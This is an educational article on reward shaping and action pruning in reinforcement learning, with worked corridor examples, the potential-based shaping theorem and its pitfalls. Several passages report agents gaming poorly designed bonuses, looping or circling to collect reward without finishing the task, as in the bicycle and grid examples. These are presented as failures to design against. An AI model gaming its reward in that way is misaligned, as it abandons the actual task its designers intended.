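# Reward shaping and action pruning as human guidance in reinforcement learning

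## The learning problem, the two kinds of guidance, and how help is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Nobody shows it the right action, but over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward.

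An adviser can spare the agent some of this trial and error. The adviser is a person who knows something about the task, or a program standing in for such a person. In reward shaping, the adviser adds an extra reward, F, to the task's own reward, and the agent learns from the sum of the two. This lets the adviser reward progress before the agent reaches the goal. In action pruning, the adviser stops certain actions from taking effect in certain states, to save the agent from useless attempts or to protect the world from harmful ones.

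Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot learning household chores, whose engineers adjust its rewards as it learns and step in before it damages itself or the furniture or hurts someone. They propose that both methods are cases of one scheme, the protocol program, which sits between the agent and its environment. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* identifies four phases in which people take part: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. Shaping and pruning take place in the learning phase, even when the adviser wrote the rules beforehand.

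### The task as a Markov decision process

The usual formal model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

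A small example is a corridor of five cells in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left, right or down. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, which is one attempt at the task. Moving down from cell 1, 2 or 3 drops the agent into lava, which gives −200 and also ends the episode. Every other move gives 0, and a move into a wall (left or down from cell 0) leaves the agent where it was. The corridor simplifies a grid that Abel and colleagues use, with the same rewards for the goal and lava.

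The agent tries to maximise its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, a sum in which later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Murphy (2025), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets γ by treating the interaction as if it had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

Two functions describe how good things can get. The optimal value V*(s) is the best expected return obtainable from state s. Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. They are linked by Bellman's equation:

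Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)], with V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a)

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states the action might lead to. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the average drops out and we can work out the values backwards from the goal. From cell 3, a move right gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the episode, so V*(3) = 1. From cell 2, the same move gives no reward and leads to cell 3, so V*(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Then V*(1) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and V*(0) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Cell 4 has value 0 because no reward can follow the end of an episode.

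| Cell | V* | Q* of left | Q* of right | Q* of down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.81 | −200 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 | −200 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | −200 |

The best policy goes right in every cell. Going right is worth only 0.07 to 0.19 more than going left, and the difference is due entirely to the discount. Murphy makes this point with a very similar row of cells. At γ = 1, left and right would tie at 1 in every cell, since the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later. At γ = 0, only the final step to the goal would have positive value.

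### How the agent learns

An agent that knew the transition probabilities and rewards could compute this table without taking any actions. Reinforcement learning is used when the agent knows neither.

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action, often starting at 0. After each step it nudges a single entry towards what the step revealed:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

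The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the old estimate toward a new one, and the bracket is the difference between the two. The new estimate is built from the reward just received and the best entry for the next state. With η = 1 and an agent that happens to walk straight to the goal each time, the goal's value spreads back one cell per episode. The first walk changes only Q(3, right), which becomes 1. On the second walk, the move from cell 2 to cell 3 uses that value, and Q(2, right) becomes 0.9. The third walk brings 0.81 to cell 1, and the fourth brings 0.729 to cell 0. To keep exploring, a Q-learner commonly follows an ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest entry. Murphy states that the table provably converges to Q* if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often,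 including the three moves into lava in the corridor.

A policy-gradient agent uses no table and adjusts its policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network that takes the state and outputs a score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b). Logits of 0 for left, 2 for right and −1 for down become probabilities of about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. The agent draws its action from these probabilities. REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, changes the network's weights so that actions followed by a high return become more probable and actions followed by a negative return become less probable. Since the exponential of a finite number is never zero, a softmax policy gives every action some chance, including a step into lava. An action mask, one form of pruning, sets the probability of a pruned action to zero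 before the agent draws.

### Why unguided exploration is expensive

Before its first reward, an agent in the corridor has no reason to prefer one move to another. If it chooses each of its three actions with probability one third, it reaches the goal in 1 episode out of 13 and falls into the lava in the other 12. It should therefore expect twelve falls, for a total penalty of 2,400, before it first collects its +1. In a longer corridor of ten cells, with lava under all the middle ones, the chance of success drops to 1 in 1,597. Murphy calls the general problem sparse reward. Almost every state and action gives no reward, so the agent gets feedback only when it happens upon one of the few that do.

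A Q-learner does better than chance because it learns from its falls. With η = 1, one fall from cell 1 writes −200 into the table, and from then on the agent moves down from cell 1 only when the ε-greedy rule picks an action at random. But the table does not generalise, so the entries for cells 2 and 3 stay unchanged until the agent falls from each of those cells too. Learning all three entries this way incurs a total penalty of 600, in a task where success earns a reward of 1.

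No algorithm can escape this without outside information. Imagine a second corridor, identical except that moving down from cell 2 pays +5. An agent that has never made that move has had the same experience in both corridors, so it must behave the same way in both. If it always avoids the move, it misses the best policy in the second corridor, but if it tries the move, it burns in the first. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that robots and other physical systems need prior knowledge of the environment to anticipate danger without harmful trial and error.

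An adviser has such knowledge, and the two methods deliver it at different times. A shaping reward for each step right gives the agent feedback from its first move, long before it has seen the goal. Because the reward comes after the action, it can make the agent favour right so early that falls become rare, but it cannot stop the agent from moving down. Pruning acts before the move takes effect. The adviser can mask "down" in cells 1 to 3, or let the agent choose it and then block the move. Both prevent falls, but if only those three moves are pruned, the agent still has to learn that right is better than left.

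### Measuring help

Sample efficiency is how little experience the agent needs to reach a given performance. The direct way to measure it is to fix a performance threshold and count the steps until the agent passes it. In the corridor, only the straight walk from cell 0 would pass a threshold of 0.7, because a single wasted step lowers the return from 0.729 to 0.656. The alternative is to fix the number of steps and compare performance at the end. Atari-100k, a benchmark of 26 video games, sets the limit at 100,000 steps. In both cases the evaluator has to score the agent on the task's own reward, because a shaped agent's total includes the adviser's bonuses and may rise only because the agent is collecting more of them.

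Counting the steps to reach a threshold ignores what happens during them. By this measure, an agent that falls fifty times and passes the threshold after 300 steps beats one that never falls and needs 400. The total reward during learning corrects for this by adding up the task's rewards from the first step to the last.

Regret measures the same history against the best possible one. For an agent that uses policy π_n in episode n, the cumulative regret after N episodes is

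R(N) = Σ from n = 1 to N of [J(π*) − J(π_n)]

where J is a policy's expected return from the start and π* is the optimal policy. A policy that steps back once and then goes on to the goal has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.590, and so adds 0.139 to the regret. A policy that goes right and then down has a return of −180 and adds 180.7. One such fall weighs as much as 1,300 episodes of dawdling. Theorists mostly ask how fast regret grows. For tasks small enough to fit in a table, Murphy gives the best achievable worst case as proportional to √(HSAT), leaving out logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. Regret per step then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Simple regret, by contrast, counts only the gap that remains at the last step, and so forgives everything before it.

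The same guidance can look nearly useless by one of these measures and valuable by another. Abel and colleagues tested pruning in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, which they altered so that moving the paddle above a speed limit brought a large penalty. A program blocked one agent from exceeding the limit, and a second agent learned without help. After 400,000 actions the two performed almost equally well, so the guidance made little difference to final performance. But the unguided agent's total return over the whole period was about five times worse, because it incurred penalties while learning the speed limit.

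### Two meanings of safety

Training is safe if the agent does no unacceptable harm while it learns, and a finished policy is safe if the agent does none when following it after learning has stopped. Either can be safe without the other.

An ε-greedy Q-learner in the corridor keeps falling into the lava even after its Q-table is perfect. Its greedy policy always goes right and never falls, but with ε = 0.1 the agent still explores, and it falls in about one episode in ten until somebody lowers ε. These falls waste only computing time in a simulator, but each one would wreck a real robot.

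Wendl and colleagues make safe training part of the problem by scoring harm as a cost, separate from the reward, and requiring the policy's expected discounted cost to stay within a budget d in every training episode. Within that budget, the agent may perform poorly during training, which only adds to the regret. They contrast this with earlier methods that guarantee a good policy at the end of training but allow arbitrarily poor performance before then. A smaller d makes the requirement stricter. If a fall has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.05 still permits a policy that falls from cell 1 in one episode out of eighteen. Abel and colleagues describe catastrophic actions, which are so harmful that the agent should never take them, even once. Ruling these out requires a budget of zero.

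Training can be safe even when the policy is poor. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) describes tests on a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, in which the learner could choose only among controller settings that the designers had built to be safe. The average total reward was −1,914 when a tenth of the learner's choices were random, −2,143 when three tenths were, and −2,353 when all were. The drone flew worse as the choices became more random, but it stayed safe throughout because every available setting was safe, and learning affected only how well it flew.

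A restriction of this kind protects the agent only while it is in place. Suppose a Q-learner trains in the corridor with "down" masked in cells 1 to 3. It never falls into the lava, but it also never tries those three moves, so their Q-values stay at the initial 0, although the true values are −200. Its greedy policy goes right, since 0.81 is more than 0. But if the adviser lifts the mask while the agent is still exploring, its next random move may be its first fall.

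## How to write a shaping reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

An extra reward for progress can make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it gained reward on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

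### How large a bonus creates a loop

The same thing happens in the five-cell corridor. Suppose the adviser adds a bonus b to every step right, including the last one. From cell 3, finishing then pays 1 + b. The alternative is to step left for nothing, step right again for b, and repeat this forever. If L is the value of that loop from cell 3, then

L = 0 + γ(b + γL), so L = γb / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9 this comes to 4.74b. The loop is worth more than finishing when 4.74b > 1 + b, or b > 0.268 approximately. At b = 0.3 the loop is worth 1.42 and finishing is worth 1.3, so an optimal agent walks to cell 3 and then moves between cells 2 and 3 forever. It scores 0 on the task's own reward, while the straight walk would have scored 0.729.

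Making the bonus smaller doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the threshold depends on details of the task. At γ = 0.99 the threshold drops to about 0.02, since later laps count for almost as much as the first. Without discounting, every positive bonus is too large. Klassen gives an example in which each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the adviser adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back then give a net reward of 1, so enough laps will outweigh any reward for reaching the goal.

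Learning programs do find such loops. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that started in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right, and received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. The agent learned by Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning whose updates use the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. Over 100 episodes its performance got worse, as it learned to collect the bonus indefinitely without reaching the goal.

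### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that rules this out. The adviser gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards the agent for the change in potential on each move:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Apart from the discount, the agent gains as much shaping reward by moving to a higher-scored state as it loses by moving back. They proved that the shaped reward R + F has exactly the same optimal policies as R, whatever scores the adviser chooses.

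The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

Σ from t = 0 to N − 1 of γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Arriving in s₁ adds γΦ(s₁) to the sum. Leaving s₁ one step later adds −Φ(s₁), discounted once, and the two cancel. The terms for every state between the start and the end cancel the same way, so the agent's route, including any loops, doesn't affect the sum. If the task never ends, the last term, γᴺΦ(s_N), approaches zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task ends, the adviser sets the final state's potential to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot influence because s₀ precedes its first action. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

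Applied from any state s, the same sum gives

Q*_shaped(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that this amount is also the same for every policy, including bad ones. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum in the shaped task therefore also falls 0.1 short in the original task, which matters in practice because agents rarely learn a perfect policy.

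An adviser who knows only that the goal lies to the right can now repair the corridor bonus. Suppose Φ is 0.25 times the cell number, and 0 at the goal and the lava. Shaping then adds 0.225, 0.2 and 0.175 to the reward for steps right from cells 0, 1 and 2, and subtracts 0.25, 0.275 and 0.3 for steps left from cells 1, 2 and 3. Some moves within a loop still earn a positive reward. But from cell 3, shuttling forever is worth −0.75 and finishing is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the difference is still 1, as it was before shaping.

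### Whether other forms can work

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without the potential form changes the best policy in at least one task. The idea is to compare two routes from a state x to an end state e. The direct route collects F(x,e), and a detour through a state y collects F(x,y) + γF(y,e). If these totals are equal for every x and y, then F(x,y) = F(x,e) − γF(y,e), which is the potential form with Φ(s) = −F(s,e). If they differ by Δ for some x and y, one can construct a task where the agent must choose between the two routes and the route with less shaping reward has a task return higher by Δ/2. Adding the shaping reward then makes the other route the better choice.

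Other kinds of bonus can still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, a plain bonus of 0.2 per step right is below the threshold and leaves the best policy unchanged, but the adviser must know the layout, the discount factor and the size of the prize to be sure of this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, a larger set than potential shaping alone. An adviser with only partial knowledge of the task may not be able to use the rest of that set. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential shaping is still the only safe addition even for advisers who have certain kinds of information about the transition probabilities.

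### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal choice is the optimal value function, Φ = V*. With this potential, each move in the corridor earns the total reward (task plus shaping) shown in the table.

| Cell | Left | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.073 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 1 | −0.154 | 0 | −200.81 |
| 2 | −0.171 | 0 | −200.9 |
| 3 | −0.19 | 0 | −201 |

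Every correct step earns 0 and every mistake earns less than 0. For example, a step back from cell 2 to cell 1 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. In the original task, the agent couldn't tell which direction was better until the goal's value had spread back through the corridor. With shaping, the immediate reward ranks the moves correctly, so an agent that ignored future rewards would still act optimally.

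An adviser who knew V* would not need a learning agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate of V*. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made one for a grid where each step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress per move, so they estimated the value of a state as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. If it has passed n of these five subgoals, and the whole trip takes about t steps, the estimate is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. The 0.5 treats the current leg as half finished. A person can write either formula without solving the task, but the theorem does not cover how much such estimates shorten learning.

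### Two details that break the guarantee

The discount factor in F has to be the agent's own. Suppose the adviser leaves it out in the corridor and uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of twice the optimal value, which is 2 in cell 3 and 1.8 in cell 2. Finishing from cell 3 then gives a return of 1 − 2 = −1. Shuttling between the two cells forever loses 0.2 on each trip out and regains 0.2 on each trip back, for a discounted total of only −0.105, so the optimal agent never finishes. With γ restored, finishing is still worth −1 but shuttling drops to −2. Without γ, the potentials no longer cancel, and the agent in effect receives an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s) for every step it spends in state s. Anyone who tunes the agent's discount factor has to change it in the shaping formula as well.

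The potential also has to be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why with a state that leads to two goals. The first goal gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the starting state has a potential of 0, the agent gets 1,000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. This happens because the shaped return includes the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent ends up.

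Two similar rules do not solve the problem. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the leftover term to the state before the goal. The 1999 paper required zero shaping rewards for actions taken *from* the goal, which does not affect the reward for reaching it. The problem can occur even in a task with only one goal. If cell 4 in the corridor has potential −2, finishing from cell 3 is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, before subtracting Φ(3), which is subtracted for every policy. Wandering forever is worth 0 before the same subtraction, so the agent stays away from the goal.

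The state in which an episode times out also counts as an end state, which is easy to overlook. Suppose Φ equals the cell number, except that it is 0 at the goal, and each corridor episode stops after nine steps. If an agent walks to cell 3 and moves back and forth until it times out there, the leftover term adds 0.9⁹ × 3 = 1.16 to its return, more than the 0.729 it would get for finishing the task. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off removes the leftover term. Grześ adds that the same state can keep its ordinary potential in every episode that does not stop there.

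### The same effect from a different starting table

An agent that keeps its Q-values in a table can apply a potential even more simply, by adding it to the initial Q-values instead of shaping the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

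This is easy to check in the corridor. Suppose Φ = V*, the learning rate is 1 and the shaped learner's table starts at 0. Its first step back from cell 2 to cell 1 changes the entry for "left" in cell 2 from 0 to −0.171. The unshaped learner starts with 0.9 for every action in cell 2 and 0.81 for every action in cell 1. The same step gives no reward and replaces 0.9 with 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is also a change of −0.171. The general proof extends this calculation by induction. If the two tables have changed equally so far, the extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in the shaped learner's reward matches the effect of the extra Φ in the unshaped learner's starting values, so the next change is equal too.

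The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore behave identically if they choose by comparing Q-values within a state, as greedy, ε-greedy and softmax rules all do. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa and related methods.

This equivalence also explains why potential shaping is safe for such agents. Given enough exploration, Q-learning converges to the right values from any starting table, so a bad potential only gives the agent bad starting values. When the table is small, the adviser can therefore set the starting values directly instead of changing the reward function. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks. A network has no separate entry to set for each state, and each update affects its estimates for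 many states.

### Advice about actions

The equivalence also shows a weakness of potentials defined on states, which give every action in a state the same starting value. Even with Φ = V*, the Q-learner starts with a value of 0.81 for left, right and down in cell 1, so it learns to avoid the lava only after falling into it.

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan dealt with this in 2003 by letting the potential depend on the action as well. The shaping reward becomes

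F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The potentials cancel as before, but what remains is −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions. The agent therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses, and pick the action with the largest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

Without this correction, good advice can lead the agent to do the opposite. Suppose the adviser recommends going right in the corridor by setting Φ(s, right) = 1 and all other potentials to 0. After learning, the shaped value of right in cell 2 is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while the value of left is still 0.729. An agent that uses only these values goes left. If it adds the potential back, it compares 0.9 with 0.729 and goes right. The advice also works from the first move, when all Q-values are 0 and the choice depends only on the potential. Similarly, a potential of −200 for "down" in cells 1 to 3 would keep the agent's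 greedy choices out of the lava before it had ever fallen in, though its random exploratory moves could still take it there.

### Potentials that change during learning

An adviser may want to revise a potential as training goes on. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko showed that this is safe if each reward uses the potential in force at the moment the agent leaves a state and the one in force at the moment it arrives in the next:

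F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

The value added when the agent arrives in s′ at time t + 1 is then the same value subtracted when it leaves, and the sum still reduces to −Φ₀(s₀). The cancellation fails if the program uses the old potential for both terms and then revises it. If the adviser lowers a state's potential just after the agent arrives there, the agent keeps the difference as extra reward. Bahrpeyma lists the other conditions, which are bounded potentials, a zero potential at the end of each episode, and no use of information that was unavailable when the agent made the move.

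Bahrpeyma also points out that the scope of the guarantee depends on what determines the potential, which users of the theorem tend to miss. If the potential follows a timetable fixed in advance, one can treat time as part of the state, and the guarantee applies to the original task. If it depends on the agent's value estimates or stored experience, the guarantee applies only to a much larger problem whose states include those quantities, and this does not ensure that the original task's optimal policy stays optimal.

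### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People often find it more natural to say "going right is good here" than to score states, but such advice is awkward to express as a potential. If an adviser encourages an action in two neighbouring states by giving it a potential of 1 in both, then without discounting, the shaping reward for taking it from one state to the next is 1 − 1 = 0, so the action isn't encouraged.

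Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to solve this with a potential that the agent learns. The adviser supplies any reward function R†, such as 1 for every move right. The agent learns a second set of values, Φ(s,a), alongside its ordinary Q-values, using the *negative* of that advice as the reward. Once these values settle, they satisfy, on average, Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′). Rearranging gives γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a), so the shaping reward built from Φ equals the original advice. They claimed that if Φ started at 0, the agent could act greedily on its shaped Q-values and still reach the optimal policy. In the 20 × 20 grid, where the raw bonus had misled the agent, it learned faster with the converted bonus than without advice.

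There was reason to doubt the claim, because if the shaping reward ends up equal to R† on average, the agent is learning from R + R†, which is the same as adding the raw bonus directly. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in the proof. For an agent in state s at time t, the shaped and unshaped values differ by the current potential Φ_t(s,a), not the initial potential Φ₀(s,a). Setting the initial potential to 0 therefore removes the need for a correction only on the first move.

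They tested this on a 2 × 2 grid with a bad adviser, who gave the agent a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. The agent using the published method never settled on the optimal policy, even when they raised the initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.5. The original experiments had not revealed the flaw because they used only helpful advice.

Adding Φ_t back at each choice restored the optimal policy, but even with a good adviser, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no adviser. Φ learns from the negated advice, so encouragement makes it steadily more negative. The correction adds the current Φ to Q-values that the agent learned when Φ was less negative, and this mismatch lowers the corrected values of the actions the adviser recommended.

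Behboudian and colleagues then proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice only to choose actions. The agent learns its Q-values from the task's reward alone, learns Φ separately from the advice, and chooses the action with the largest Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the advice has no influence. PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid even with bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, slightly on the small grid and more clearly on the 20 × 20 grid and in a pole-balancing task.

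The experiments make PIES look slightly better than it is, because the researchers tuned C to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, they faded out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone using PIES on a new task has to choose C without knowing whether the advice is good. A poor choice slows learning, though the agent can still recover once ξ reaches 0.

Another approach gives the agent an arbitrary bonus and subtracts it later. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* for bonuses that a program generates for itself, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses depend on the agent's history and do not naturally take the potential form. The method gives them as usual during an episode, then subtracts their sum on the last step, adjusted for discounting. After discounting, the bonuses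 add up to zero in every episode, so only their timing can affect learning. In two small grid tasks, this stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy.

The approach requires episodes that end, and on long tasks the deduction comes very late. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 successor by the same group that instead adjusts the bonus at every step, using the agent's estimates of which actions serve the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, the successor kept the benefit of the exploration bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. Its guarantee assumes that training eventually settles on a stable policy.

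### Replay buffers and normalised rewards

The theorem identifies the optimal policies of the shaped task, but it does not guarantee that a given program will find them. Programs that learn with neural networks also handle rewards in ways that the proof does not cover.

Many of them keep a replay buffer, a store of past moves from which the agent learns repeatedly. This is harmless with a fixed potential, since the shaping reward for a move is the same whenever the program computes it. If the potential changes, the stored rewards go out of date, and a careless update can recreate the original loop. Suppose the potentials of cells 2 and 3 were 0.9 and 1 when the agent moved between them, and have since doubled. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old one for the state it left, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.9 for the stored step right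 and 0.9 × 1.8 − 1 = 0.62 for the stored step left. Both are positive, so the agent is rewarded for moving back and forth between the two cells.

Bahrpeyma compares the consistent alternatives. A program can store both potentials with each move and reuse the reward the agent received. This keeps the history accurate, but each batch mixes rewards from different versions of the potential, and the network's target keeps shifting. A program can instead recompute both terms with the current potential. Each batch then correctly applies one fixed potential, but the learning problem changes with each revision. Bahrpeyma suggests revising the potential only at set intervals and emptying or reweighting the buffer each time, which loses some of the data. The review found no controlled experiment comparing these options. Agents that learn only from fresh experience avoid stale rewards, although their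 target still changes whenever the potential changes.

Updates that add up rewards over several steps need the same care. If the potential changes during those steps, the value used when the agent arrives in a state has to equal the value used when it leaves that state.

Reward normalisation rescales rewards during training to keep them in a convenient range. Dividing R + F by a fixed positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because Ng and colleagues' theorem allows positive scaling. Dividing by a running estimate that changes from step to step stops the shaping terms from cancelling, as mismatched potentials do. Subtracting the average reward is worse in tasks that end. If early falls into the lava have brought the average down to −0.5, subtracting it adds 0.5 to every step. From cell 3, leaving aside the shaping terms that cancel, finishing then gives a return of 1.5, while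 wandering forever gives 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Bahrpeyma recommends tracking the task reward and the shaping reward separately, since normalising their sum can also change how much each contributes to learning.

When a network learns the potential, the program also has to set the potential to zero at the end of each episode, because training does not make the network output zero there.

Adding a constant c to the potential of every state except the end states leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It lowers the reward for each ordinary step by (1 − γ)c and the reward for the last step by c, so the discounted total return changes by −c under every policy. However, Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that such shifts measurably change how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning, and therefore advises tuning the constant.

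## When a shaping reward speeds up learning and when it does not

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but their theorem does not guarantee that the agent finds it sooner. A potential of zero everywhere meets the theorem's conditions and has no effect. A potential that rises with distance from the goal also meets them, but it initially draws the agent away from the goal. Even a good potential may not speed up learning. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) points out that an ordinary learning algorithm keeps exploring for long-term consequences even if the shaped reward already reflects them.

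### A shorter wait for informative rewards

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, trace the benefit of shaping to the delay between a decision and the feedback that reveals whether it was right, which they measure by the reward horizon. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state the optimal policy visits, comparing plans of H steps is enough to identify the best first action. The returns of those plans must also have little enough noise that comparing them takes a reasonable number of trials.

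In the five-cell corridor, the reward horizon without shaping is 4. No three-step plan from cell 0 reaches the goal, so every such plan that avoids the lava earns 0. With three actions and four steps, the agent has 81 plans to compare. If the adviser uses the potential from the previous section, 0.25 times the cell number, a step right from cell 0 immediately earns 0.225 and the other two actions earn 0. Right also has the highest immediate reward in cells 1, 2 and 3, so the horizon falls to 1 and the agent has only three actions to compare. The potential undervalues cell 3, at 0.75 instead of 1, but the horizon is still 1 because the moves are ranked correctly.

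Laud and DeJong turned this idea into a bound on learning time by analysing a simple algorithm. In each state, the algorithm tries every H-step policy several times, fixes the first action of the best one and moves on. If there are A actions and each can lead to at most k next states, there are at most kᴴ⁻¹Aᴴ policies to try. With four actions and k = 2, that limit is 16,384 policies for a horizon of 5 and 32 for a horizon of 2. The total learning time is exponential in the horizon, but it depends on the number of states the optimal policy visits rather than the number in the whole task, which may be far larger.

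This algorithm is impractical, and Laud and DeJong say that conventional algorithms are hard to analyse in the same way. But they found that an ε-greedy Q-learner also benefits from a shorter reward horizon. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same result for a grid with random moves and for a simulated two-legged walker.

As in the corridor example, one step is enough when Φ = V*. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) proved in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that this holds in any task, although only on average when outcomes are random. In that case, a correct move can land the agent in a poor state and earn a negative reward, so the agent still needs several tries to judge the move. For rewards designed from scratch, Littman and co-authors (2022) similarly propose making the best action stand out as clearly as possible from the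 others and keeping the necessary lookahead short.

### A shorter planning horizon, at the price of bias

An agent with γ = 0.99 takes account of rewards roughly 100 steps ahead. It does so even if the adviser's potential is perfect and the next reward would be enough. Cheng and colleagues therefore change the discount factor along with the reward. The adviser supplies a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at V*(s) just as a potential is, and the agent learns from

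reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), discount factor: λγ

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent is trained on the original task, while at λ = 0 it looks one step ahead and uses the heuristic to estimate the value of everything after that. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the discount factor is 0.495, so the agent plans about two steps ahead.

Cheng and colleagues note that the experience an agent needs grows at least with the square of the horizon, and that OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, learned from episodes of about 20,000 steps. But a shorter horizon makes the agent depend on the heuristic. Potential-based shaping does not have this weakness. Suppose an adviser in the corridor wrongly scores cell 1 at 1 and cell 3 at 0.5. At λ = 0, an agent in cell 2 compares 0.9 × 1 for going left with 0.9 × 0.5 for going right, and goes left. If the adviser used the same scores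 as a potential and kept the full discount factor, the best policy would still go right. Cheng and colleagues limit the bias from the heuristic by raising λ towards 1 during training, so that the agent relies on the heuristic early and on its own experience later.

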